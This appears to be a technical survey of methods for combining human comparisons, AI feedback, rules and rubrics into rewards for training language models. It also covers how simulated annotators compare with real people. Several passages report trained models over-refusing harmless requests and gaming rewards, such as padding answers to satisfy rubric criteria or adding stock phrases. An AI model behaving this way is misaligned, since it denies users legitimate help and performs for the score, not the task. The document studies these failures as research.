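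| Threshold | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None sent | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 1.40 | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 1.30 | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All sent | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty worked better than choosing at random, but most of the improvement came from using the better judge at all. The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs: 3,007 seconds at the lowest threshold, compared with 2,615 for the same number of random pairs. People would probably also take longer to judge these pairs, so the number of questions understates their workload.

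This router would miss many conflicts between sources. It is designed to send on pairs unlike anything in the training data, but not pairs where the predicted preference is close to even. If demonstrations and comparisons ranked familiar behavior in opposite ways, the model would predict a small reward gap with low uncertainty, and the router would leave the pair with the reward model. To detect such conflicts, a router would need a separate prediction from each source.

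Other measures of uncertainty can be much worse. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that sending the cases with the smallest score gaps to a better judge captured only 5% of the possible gain, because a small gap can also mean that the answers are equally good. Asking the original judge for confidence intervals and sending the cases with the widest ones captured 26%. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty-aware reward models, first rules out settings whose calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) is above 0.05. This is a sensible minimum, but a model that is well calibrated on average can still be overconfident on the contested cases.

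A developer can also use human labels to set the threshold, as in *Trust or Escalate* (2024), where a language-model judge abstains when its confidence is too low. The developer picks a tolerated error rate, such as 10%, and the method guarantees with high probability that the judge agrees with the majority of annotators at least 90% of the time when it answers. A stricter target means more abstentions, and each one needs a person, a better judge or a safe default. An assistant can put off booking a flight for an hour while it waits for an answer, but a car in traffic still has to choose a following distance in the meantime.

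## Mixing human comparisons, AI feedback and rules in language model training

A chatbot in training produces answers far faster than people can judge them. Developers therefore supplement human comparisons with cheaper signals, namely judgments by another language model and rules that a program or a model can check. When these signals disagree, the developer's way of combining them determines which one has the most influence on training.

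### Three signals and their typical errors

Human comparisons can capture qualities that are hard to write down, such as whether an essay is coherent. But when instructions are incomplete, annotators fall back on their own habits. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who favored answers about self-harm with a US hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere. Gaps in the data can do more damage. In the paper's first set of human safety labels, only a third of the harmless requests came with a refusal that annotators had ranked low. The chatbot trained on these labels refused every harmless request in the test, although the safety labels made up just 1% of the reward model's data.

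In AI feedback, a language model compares or scores answers, usually by following written principles. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that an AI comparison cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. AI judges have their own biases, such as favoring an answer because of its position in the pair. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, their largest model picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and their smallest did so in 56%. They averaged the judgments from both orders, which cancels this bias but not others, such as a preference for a certain style.

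Rule-based rewards come from checks, such as whether a math answer is right or a program passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends them wherever a task allows, because a program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is harder for a model in training to exploit than a learned reward. But a check measures only what its author thought to include. Some rules, such as "the refusal is not judgmental", need a language model to apply them, so they can fail in the same ways as AI feedback.

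### Pooling the labels

The simplest way to combine human and AI comparisons is to train one reward model on all of them. Each source is then weighted by its number of labels. At the prices above, splitting the budget evenly buys about eleven AI labels for each human one. If people and the AI consistently disagree about some kind of answer, a reward model with β = 1 will score the answer the AI prefers higher by log(11), or about 2.4 units.

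Lee and colleagues pooled human and AI labels to train a reward model for summarizing Reddit posts. In 71% of comparisons, people preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model trained only on demonstrations. The figure was 74% when the reward model had only human labels, but the difference was not significant, so adding AI labels had no clear effect. They suggest training on AI feedback first and then refining the result with human feedback, but did not test this.

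Training on AI labels alone worked about as well as training on human labels alone. Models trained on AI labels beat the demonstration-only model 71% of the time on summaries and 63% on helpful dialogue, compared with 73% and 64% for models trained on human labels. People judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human labels. This suggests that pooling the labels added little because either source was enough, at least for these tasks.

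The AI labels agreed with human ones on 78% of the summary pairs, slightly more often than annotators are estimated to agree with each other (73% to 77%). This comparison favors the AI, because Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the annotator had been very confident. A reward model trained on AI labels also predicted human preferences less accurately than one trained on human labels (74% against 79%), even though people liked the resulting summaries equally. Agreement with human labels therefore doesn't fully predict how useful a feedback source will be.

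Later work treats AI labels as biased measurements and tries to correct the bias. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 2026 method that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and is guaranteed, under certain assumptions, to recover human preferences. The method is a form of the trusted-subset approach in which people are the trusted source.

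### Dividing the labels by topic

A developer can avoid some conflicts by giving each source its own subject. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used people to judge helpfulness and a language model to judge harmlessness. Their method has four main steps:

1. A helpful chatbot answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticizes and revises its answers according to written principles. A fresh model learns to imitate the revisions.
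2. That model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model picks the less harmful one, following one of 16 principles drawn at random.
3. One reward model trains on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
4. The chatbot trains on the combined reward.

Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbot less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project that asked annotators only to pick the more harmless answer, and they often picked evasive replies. In the final test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained their objections over evasive ones. The crowdworkers therefore judged the chatbot trained on human labels by a standard that its annotators had never been given. The experiment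 shows that AI labels can replace human ones for harmlessness, but not that they are better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

Bai and colleagues also had to make the AI judge less confident. When it reasoned step by step before choosing, its stated probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the chatbot learned to give extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked best. A label of 60% trains the reward model towards a gap of only log(0.6/0.4), or 0.4 units, between the two answers' scores, while a label of 100% pushes the gap to be as large as possible. The limit therefore reduces the influence of the AI labels without an explicit weight.

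Dividing the feedback by topic leaves open how to judge requests that involve both topics, such as a question about medication that could be innocent or dangerous. For these requests, the reward model has to generalize from both sets of labels, which implicitly weights them in the same way as pooling.

### Deciding who labels each item

A developer can choose a human or AI annotator for each item instead of assigning whole topics, as Miranda and colleagues proposed in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024). Having people and models work together may be best. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared labels from several procedures with labels that people had already verified. People without AI tools matched the verified labels 81% of the time on one group of tasks and 76% on another. Human-guided AI labeling matched them 87% and 77% of the time, and adding retrieved examples raised this to 93% and 84%. People without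 tools did particularly poorly by comparison on objective tasks, where checking facts helps. The verified labels came from the same project, so the comparison may favor the project's own procedure.

When each item is routed to either a person or the AI for its only label, conflicts between them are hidden, not resolved. A developer who wants to know where people and the AI disagree should have both label a random sample.

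### Adding rewards together

Pooling, topics and routing all combine labels before the reward model trains. A developer can also keep the signals separate and combine their scores. Suppose answer A scores 3.0 on the preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) and answer B scores 1.5. A breaks a rule, so its rule score is 0, and B obeys it, so its rule score is 1. For the second row of the table, suppose also that across many answers the standard deviation is 2 for preference scores and 0.5 for rule scores.

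| Way of combining | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3.0 | 2.5 | A |
| Divide each score by its standard deviation, then add | 1.5 | 2.75 | B |
| Veto answers that break the rule | Excluded | 1.5 | B |

A has the higher plain sum only because preference scores happen to vary more than rule scores. Any weight above 1.5 on the rule would reverse the result. Dividing each type of score by its standard deviation amounts to giving the rule a weight of 4.

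Mu and colleagues fitted such weights from examples. They broke OpenAI's sample safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology", and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true. The total reward is

R(answer) = preference score + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(answer)

where φᵢ is one of these probabilities, or a summary of several, and wᵢ is its weight. To fit the weights, they generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. The loss for each pair is

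max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. If B should beat A in the example, the fitted weight on the rule would have to be at least 2.5. The method needed only 518 human-labeled answers, which the researchers used to tune the instructions for the grading model.

In a human evaluation, the chatbot trained with rules avoided disallowed content in 97% of its answers and answered 97% of the safe requests. A chatbot trained on human safety labels always avoided disallowed content but answered only 85% of the safe requests. The F1 score, which balances the two measures, was 97.1 with rules, 91.7 with human safety labels and 95.8 with no safety training, but the evaluation had only 70 prompts that called for a firm refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, 69% of answers were acceptable without safety training, 96% with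 rules and 99.8% with human labels.

The ablations on a smaller model come closer to isolating the effect of the mixing rule. The table shows automated scores, with standard errors of up to about two points. The paper's appendix has two of the column headings swapped.

| Reward on safety prompts | No disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Refusals in the right style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 85% | 96% | 0% |
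| Preferences including human safety labels | 99% | 75% | 94% |
| Helpfulness preferences and rules, fitted weights | 95% | 94% | 77% |
| The same, small weights set by hand | 96% | 90% | 3% |
| The same, hand-set weights ten times larger | 99% | 88% | 68% |
| Rules only | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| Preferences including human safety labels, and rules | 96% | 92% | 84% |

Fitting the weights mainly reduced unnecessary refusals, but it also made the chatbot slightly less safe. Adding rules to the overcautious preference model also eliminated most refusals of safe requests. The automated scores use the same statements as the reward, so they could share its errors. The largest grading model classified 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%. With small graders, the chatbot learned mostly to refuse.

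A fitted weight works only when the gaps in preference score are similar to those in the fitting data. If training later produces an answer that breaks the rule but scores 5 on the preference model, that answer will beat B by 5 to 4, even at a weight of 2.5.

### Normalizing each reward separately

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the learner converts each reward r into an advantage:

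advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With several rewards, the usual approach is to add them first and normalize the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show that this loses information. If one of two answers earns no reward, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns one of two possible rewards or both. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group, adds the results and then normalizes across the whole batch. Before that last step, the advantages are −1.41 and 1.41 if the other answer earns both rewards, so earning both counts for more than earning one.

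Separate normalization does not resolve a direct conflict, however. If A and B are the only two answers in the group, A gets 0.71 for preference and −0.71 for the rule, and B gets the reverse. Both answers total zero, so the pair doesn't push the model toward either one. Adding the scores before normalizing would give A the full advantage of 0.71 and B −0.71, even though A's total score is only half a point higher.

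Liu and colleagues give an example in which two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. They write that GDPO would produce nonzero advantages here, but with equal weights the two normalized rewards cancel exactly. This happens whenever two rewards add up to the same total for every answer in a group, because any difference between answers in one reward is matched by an equal and opposite difference in the other.

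The implicit weight of each reward also changes during training. If half of 16 answers break a rule, the standard deviation of the rule scores is 0.5. If only one breaks it, the standard deviation is 0.24, and dividing by it makes the score gap between following and breaking the rule about twice as large. This may be desirable for a safety rule, even though nobody chose it. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) also argues that normalizing rewards separately still weights them implicitly, and that conflicting rewards still interfere with each other.

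The experiments favor separate normalization overall. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. Averaged over five runs, separate normalization gave 32.8% accuracy and the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for the summed reward. A third version, which summed the rewards but did not divide by the standard deviation, reached 29.3% accuracy and never produced the right format. *LightningRL* (2026), which trains a different kind of language model for both accuracy and speed, also found that removing separate normalization made training noisier and slower and lowered peak performance. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that summing rewards before normalizing them discards information about the trade-offs between them.

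### Vetoes and conditional rewards

Liu and colleagues also trained models on competition math with two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length limit is easier to meet than answering correctly, so the models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while accuracy fell. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, but reducing it to 0.25 made a clear difference.

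If the learner adds the weighted rewards before dividing the total by its standard deviation, a weight can have no effect. When every answer to a question is wrong, for example, only the length reward varies, so the division cancels its weight. Some training recipes avoid this by discarding such questions.

Giving the easier reward, for length, only to correct answers worked better. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult math competition, for a model with seven billion parameters.

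| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Rewards added, then normalized | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Rewards normalized separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Added, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Normalized separately, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last combination beat the original model's accuracy. This is good evidence that a condition can enforce a priority that weights do not, although in this case one reward was much easier to earn than the other. Changing the weight on length also had a more predictable effect after Liu and colleagues added the condition.

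A veto goes further and removes all credit from an answer that breaks a rule. In the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for images and text, a fabricated reference or link sets the reward to zero. *V-Rubrics* (2026) combines a score for the correct final answer with partial credit for other criteria, but withholds both if the answer contains any mistake on a specified list.

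Setting a bad answer's reward to zero penalizes it only if acceptable answers score above zero. Preference scores often have an arbitrary zero point, so even good answers can score below zero, and the bad answer would then rank above them. A developer should instead set the bad answer's reward below anything an acceptable answer can earn.

A veto also turns every error by the checker into a total loss of credit. If every answer in a group breaks the rule, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing about which came closest. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) may have found this problem in a 0.8-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions by searching. Rewarding only exact matches gave worse results than partial credit in all three random seeds, even when the test counted exact matches. The paper suggests, but does not establish,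 that too few groups contained differences in reward. Adding a format reward to partial credit made results more consistent between seeds, but partial credit alone reached the highest score. Vetoes seem most suitable for rules that the model already follows most of the time.

### Rubrics

Rule-based rewards once worked mainly for tasks with a definite answer. Rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria that a language model checks, extend them to tasks such as writing reports. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rubrics as a recent extension of AI feedback, which began with pairwise comparisons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary correctness check is a rubric with a single criterion. *DR Tulu* (2025), a research assistant that searches the web, uses separate criteria for each question, and a judge model scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

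Rubrics bring the conflict between signals inside a single score. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) gives hard rules and softer principles separate weights, w_h and w_p:

score = (w_h × hard rules met + w_p × principles met) / (w_h × all hard rules + w_p × all principles)

A hard rule with a finite weight can still be outweighed by principles. Suppose two hard rules have a weight of 3 each and six principles have a weight of 1 each. An answer that breaks one hard rule but meets every principle scores 0.75, while an answer that obeys both hard rules but meets only two principles scores 0.67.

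The weights can also change over time. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) introduces criteria one at a time, giving half the total weight to the newest and dividing the rest equally among the earlier ones. With five criteria, the newest has 50% of the weight and each of the others has 12.5%. This helps the model learn each new criterion without forgetting the others, but a criterion's weight then depends on when it was introduced and may not match its importance.

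Rubric scores are often only one part of the reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adds smaller rewards for format, citations and use of search. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which correctness checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone. Each signal covered the tasks it suited, so the result is better evidence for using different signals for different tasks than for any rule for resolving conflicts between them.

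Human comparisons can also test rubrics. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a model writes several rubrics for each pair of outputs that people have compared. The method revises or discards any rubric that does not lead a judge to the human choice. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains the rubric writer, rewarding it when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. A language model also scores the rubric's quality, but the paper treats this score as secondary because only the comparisons come from people. Both methods put human judgments above the model's when the two conflict, and they need far fewer human judgments than labeling every answer would. Neither can correct a bias in the comparisons, because a rubric that avoided the bias would not match people's choices.

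### Current practice

Technical reports now describe training processes that combine several of these methods. NVIDIA first trained *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) to imitate demonstrations, then trained it on many automatically scored tasks at once, and finally used reinforcement learning from human feedback. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), one reinforcement learning stage covered safety, chat, instruction following, math and code. STEP3-VL-10B's training uses checkers for questions with known answers and a preference model for open-ended ones. Penalties then reduce the preference score for faults such as unjustified certainty or replying in the wrong language.

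Training on one kind of task at a time can undo progress on others. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that training on all the tasks together gave stable gains, while training on just one caused severe losses on other benchmarks. This compares mixing with not mixing, so it does not show how much weight each task should have. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) notes that most published recipes report only the effect of the whole mixture. It reports results for five separate add-ons to the same model, each trained on one dataset. One trained to follow constraints in single requests gained 8.3 points on a test of long conversations, so a reward can affect behavior well outside the tasks it scores.

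Developers can also combine a correctness check with demonstrations. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) did this with adversarial training and found that the model was as accurate as with the check alone, while its answers stayed closer to human ones.

### Exploiting the weakest signal

Reinforcement learning raises the total reward in whatever way is easiest, and when the reward combines several signals, the easiest way is often to exploit the least reliable one. Bai and colleagues found that too much training on AI feedback led their chatbot to add phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues had to delete stray periods and spaces that their trained models had started adding to the ends of summaries.

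Rubrics have a similar problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models before and after training on rubrics, using a panel of judges from several model families. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The gains were mostly on criteria that check whether something is present, such as completeness. A model can satisfy these by adding material, even if the answer as a whole gets worse.

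The paper separates two causes. One is that the judge sometimes accepts an answer that does not meet a criterion, and a stronger judge helps with that. The other is that the rubric leaves out an important fault, in which case a stronger judge only applies the same incomplete rubric more accurately. A common response is to add a rule for each fault found. For example, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) deducts up to half a point from answers longer than 4,096 tokens. Each rule adds another reward to the sum, with its own weight, and that reward can become the easiest one to satisfy.

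Checking the model's answers against human judgments or a panel of judges not used in training can show when the reward starts to diverge from actual quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also proposes a warning sign that requires fewer resources and is calculated from the probabilities the trained model assigns to answers. It tracked the panel's scores closely enough to suggest when to stop training.

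## Simulated people and real participants as tests of these methods

Researchers usually test reward learners on a simulated oracle, which can answer thousands of questions at almost no cost. They choose the oracle's true reward themselves, so they can measure regret exactly. They can't do this with real people, whose true reward nobody knows. But an oracle's feedback can conflict only in the ways its programmer built in.

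### From one reward to six types of feedback

The generator in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* produces an unusually wide range of feedback. For each task, it collects 50-step segments of behavior from agents trained on the true reward, drawn from 20 saved stages of training so that the data include both clumsy and skilled behavior. It then turns the reward into feedback using each segment's return, which is its total reward with later steps counting for less.

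| Feedback type | How the generator produces it |
|---|---|
| Rating | Divides the range of returns into ten equal intervals, scored 1 to 10 |
| Comparison | Prefers the higher return, and drops pairs closer than a tenth of a standard deviation |
| Correction | Lets an expert agent replay the segment from its starting point, and keeps the result if the return is higher |
| Demonstration | Uses the expert's best replays on their own |
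| Description | Groups similar situations and actions into clusters, and reports each cluster's average reward |
| Comparison of descriptions | Prefers the cluster with the higher average reward |

One noise level controls the errors in every feedback type, mostly by disturbing the reward values behind the feedback. A comparison flips only if the disturbance changes which return is higher, so mistakes fall mainly on close pairs, as people's mistakes probably do. For demonstrations, the generator adds random errors to the recorded situations and actions. This is less realistic, because a person who steers badly still produces a physically possible drive. Two feedback types with the same noise level may also differ in reliability. The paper calls its noise assumptions simple and recommends fitting them to measurements of real people.

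How researchers simulate a feedback type can also determine how well it appears to work. The two description types generally produced the best agents, and descriptions tolerated noise well. But a simulated description gives the learner the average true reward for a group of similar moments, which is very close to what the learner is trying to infer. The paper acknowledges that collecting such feedback from people would be difficult.

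### Feedback drawn from the learner's own model

A test is circular when the oracle generates feedback from the same choice formula that the learner assumes. Suppose a researcher simulates many Alices, with w equally likely to be 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Each books a flight and answers the comparison according to the formula, with β = 1. About 2% of them book the cheapest flight and then say they prefer the fastest. Of these, 96% have w = 0.5, which is what the assistant concludes when it multiplies the likelihoods.

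No other strategy, including tempering, cutting or averaging, can do better on average in this simulation, because Bayes' rule makes the best possible use of feedback that follows the assumed model. But if every Alice has w = 0.9 and books the cheapest flight on impulse, nearly all of them give the same two signals. The assistant is again 96% sure that w = 0.5, which is now wrong for every Alice.

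A simulation in which people follow the model the learner assumes can show that the software works and how fast it learns, but it can't show how to handle a conflict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli tested an earlier method on feedback drawn from the method's own Bayesian model. *From Weights to Words* (2026) also simulates 50 participants who follow its learner's model, but it does so alongside experiments with people, which is a reasonable way to use such a simulation as a check on the method.

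### Adding errors on purpose

A simulation is less circular if the oracle makes errors that the learner does not expect. The benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, starts with a perfect judge of pairs of clips and changes one thing at a time:

- It chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1.
- It gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- It skips pairs in which neither clip is good.
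- It calls close pairs equal.
- It has a short memory, so each step further back from the end of a clip counts 10% less.

Two standard learners did fairly well when the judge skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did badly when it gave wrong answers. Only the judge's short memory biases its answers in a consistent direction. The benchmark also uses only comparisons, so it doesn't test conflicts between types of feedback.

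*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses similar tests, simulating mistaken answers and two kinds of uneven memory. Its simulated "myopic" person gives less weight to the end of a clip, while *B-Pref*'s gives more, so the two papers' results for myopia are not comparable.

Baur and colleagues corrupted one source, which shows how much harm trusting an unreliable source can do, but almost random feedback does not consistently favor a different reward. To simulate a real conflict, a researcher could generate Alice's bookings from w = 0.1 and her comparisons from w = 0.9. The researcher would then have to decide which value of w represents her true reward, and that decision would largely determine which strategy performs best.

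In *The Human Factor*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, Páez Franco (2024) reversed simulated comparisons at random to represent conflicting feedback. The tests covered three control tasks and two methods of choosing which pairs to ask about. Reversing 25% of the comparisons significantly reduced performance in five of the six combinations of task and method (p = 0.0001). The exception was the simplest task, balancing a pendulum, when the learner asked about the pairs it was most uncertain about (p = 0.476). With the same method, the average score in a moon-landing task fell from −989 without reversals to about −30,000 at high levels of conflict.

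This is evidence that a standard learner is fragile when labels are wrong, though it comes from only three random seeds and limited training. It is weaker evidence about people who want different things, because they would disagree about the same pairs every time.

The thesis describes reversal rates of 40% or 50% as common levels of disagreement, and cites projects where annotators agreed 63% and 73% of the time. But two people who each get a quarter of yes-or-no judgments wrong, independently, will agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A reversal rate of 25% therefore matches the lower of these agreement rates, and the results at that rate are the most relevant to practice.

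### Human and simulated labels side by side

Christiano and colleagues compared an oracle with human contractors, who judged clips of one to two seconds. The oracle never made a mistake, although the learner's model included a 10% chance that any answer was random. In eight simulated robot tasks, with 700 human answers each, human feedback ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. In Atari games, 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as 3,300 from the oracle.

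Human feedback worked better than the oracle's in two cases. For a four-legged robot, the instructions were to prefer it standing upright, which helped it learn. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each human result came from a single training run, so the smaller differences mean little. Ibarz and colleagues later found human feedback better than the oracle's in only one of nine games, Beamrider, and similar in most of the others.

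*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger comparison involving about 100 crowdworkers. The table shows average scores on nine datasets of simulated walking, running and hopping robots, where 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert behavior. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are algorithms that train an agent on recorded behavior.

| Algorithm and type of reward network | Simulated comparisons | Human comparisons |
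|---|---|---|
| IQL, simple network | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL, simple network | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC, simple network | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With IQL, human and simulated feedback gave almost the same results. With TD3BC, human comparisons led to results 23 points worse than simulated ones for one type of network and 8 points better for the other, so a study that tested only one of these combinations could have found human comparisons either worse or better. Across three simulated driving tasks, the success rate was 71% with human comparisons and 63% with simulated ones, mostly because of a large difference in left turns.

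Yuan and colleagues also gave the workers examples and discarded labels that did not match expert judgments closely enough. In a test on the left-turn task, this raised agreement with the experts to 98%. The filtering makes the data cleaner but also removes much of the disagreement that a conflict strategy would have to handle.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a pool of 13 simulated annotators for chatbot answers, using language models with different prompts, and reversed 25% of their choices during training. They ranked methods once with people supplying the training labels and judging the results, and once with the simulation doing both. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the models that other developers had trained. This is good evidence that a simulation can rank methods correctly, at least for learning from comparisons of short chatbot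 answers.

A single GPT-4 annotator agreed with the majority of human annotators about as often as another person did (65% against 66%), but it was far more consistent than people. With human labels, optimizing too hard for the reward model made answers worse. This never happened with GPT-4's labels, so a developer relying on them would have wrongly concluded that more optimization was safe. A high agreement rate therefore doesn't show that a simulated annotator is realistic.

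Realistic simulated labels were also poor training data. A model trained on the noisy simulated labels won 43% of human-judged comparisons against a reference model, about the same as before this training (44%). Training on human labels instead raised the win rate to 55%.

Small validation studies can look more convincing than they are. In *RLHS* (2025), a language model's choice between two online stores matched the majority of 30 participants in all ten scenarios. A model that matches the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios in about 5% of such studies. The majority choice also does not show how many of the 30 participants disagreed with it.

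### What people compare

Most oracles choose the clip with the higher total reward, but people may judge clips by something else. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people look at how far a clip falls short of the best possible behavior. When actions have predictable results, this is

shortfall = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end))

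where V is the most reward that an agent could still earn from a given situation.

Suppose a driver loses 50 points for a crash and 1 for scraping a wall. In one clip, a car speeds toward a wall, and the clip ends just before a crash the car can no longer avoid. In the other, a car starts in danger and escapes with a scrape. The total rewards are 0 and −1, so an ordinary oracle prefers the first clip. The shortfalls are 50 and 0, so a judge who follows the new model prefers the second, as most people presumably would.

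Knox and colleagues tested the shortfall and total-reward models with 50 people, who learned the rules of a delivery game in which each outcome had a dollar value. Across 1,812 choices, the prediction loss was 0.57 for shortfall, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses are equivalent to giving each choice people made a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively. The improvement is modest, but the shortfall model also learned a near-optimal reward more often from small amounts of data.

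This difference can create a false conflict between feedback types. A learner that assumes people compare total rewards would conclude from the car example that scraping walls is good. A careful driver's demonstrations would then seem to contradict the comparison, even though both came from the same reward. A simulated oracle that compares total rewards would never cause this problem, so a learner could do well in simulation and still misread real people.

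*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a similar gap with five volunteers. In one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total reward, because behavior can score well and still look clumsy. The interface showed each clip's true total reward as a tiebreaker, which probably made the volunteers' other answers more like an oracle's.

### What a decisive test would look like

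A decisive test would start by having the same people give demonstrations, comparisons and ratings on one task. They would repeat some judgments later so that researchers could estimate how much of the disagreement is noise.

The researchers would also need an independent measure of what each person wants. They could assign the reward, as in the small user study by Ghosal and colleagues, and remove participants who fail a comprehension check, as Knox and colleagues did. With an assigned reward, researchers can create each cause of conflict deliberately. An unpredictable controller would add random error, a display that exaggerates gaps would add a consistent bias, and hiding some options would make the learner's choice set wrong. They could then see which strategies work for which cause.

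Experiments that assign participants a reward cannot test what happens when people's own aims differ between driving and riding. Participants would have to pursue their own preferences and later experience the results. For example, they could take several long rides without knowing which strategy produced each one, then choose which car to use again. That choice is a comparison, so it could favor strategies that rely on comparisons. Using more than one measure would reduce this problem, but probably not remove it.

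Tests should give each combination of feedback types the same amount of the person's time rather than the same number of items, because a demonstration may take minutes and a comparison seconds. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, ten expert users spent 21 minutes with each of two interfaces, one for ordinary pairwise comparisons and one for comparing groups of behaviors. They gave 87% more preferences with the group interface, and the group interface led to a better agent in seven of the ten sessions. But two equally good interfaces would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

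All the strategies should then run on the same data. Those that choose their own questions could draw them from a large pool that each person has already answered. Researchers should tune every method on separate participants, using only information that a developer would have in practice. The study would also have to be larger than most existing ones. If one strategy works better than another for 65% of people, a study that simply counts wins would need about 85 participants for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance threshold.

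Several existing datasets meet some of these conditions. Yuan and colleagues' platform supports five feedback types, but their large-scale experiments used only comparisons. Knox and colleagues released human comparisons with a known reward, and Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, released human ratings for two robot tasks. Ellis and Huang's lottery study comes closer in some ways, because the same people gave two types of feedback, choices and instructions, and then made new choices that tested both. But the test favored the earlier choices over the instructions because it also consisted of choices.
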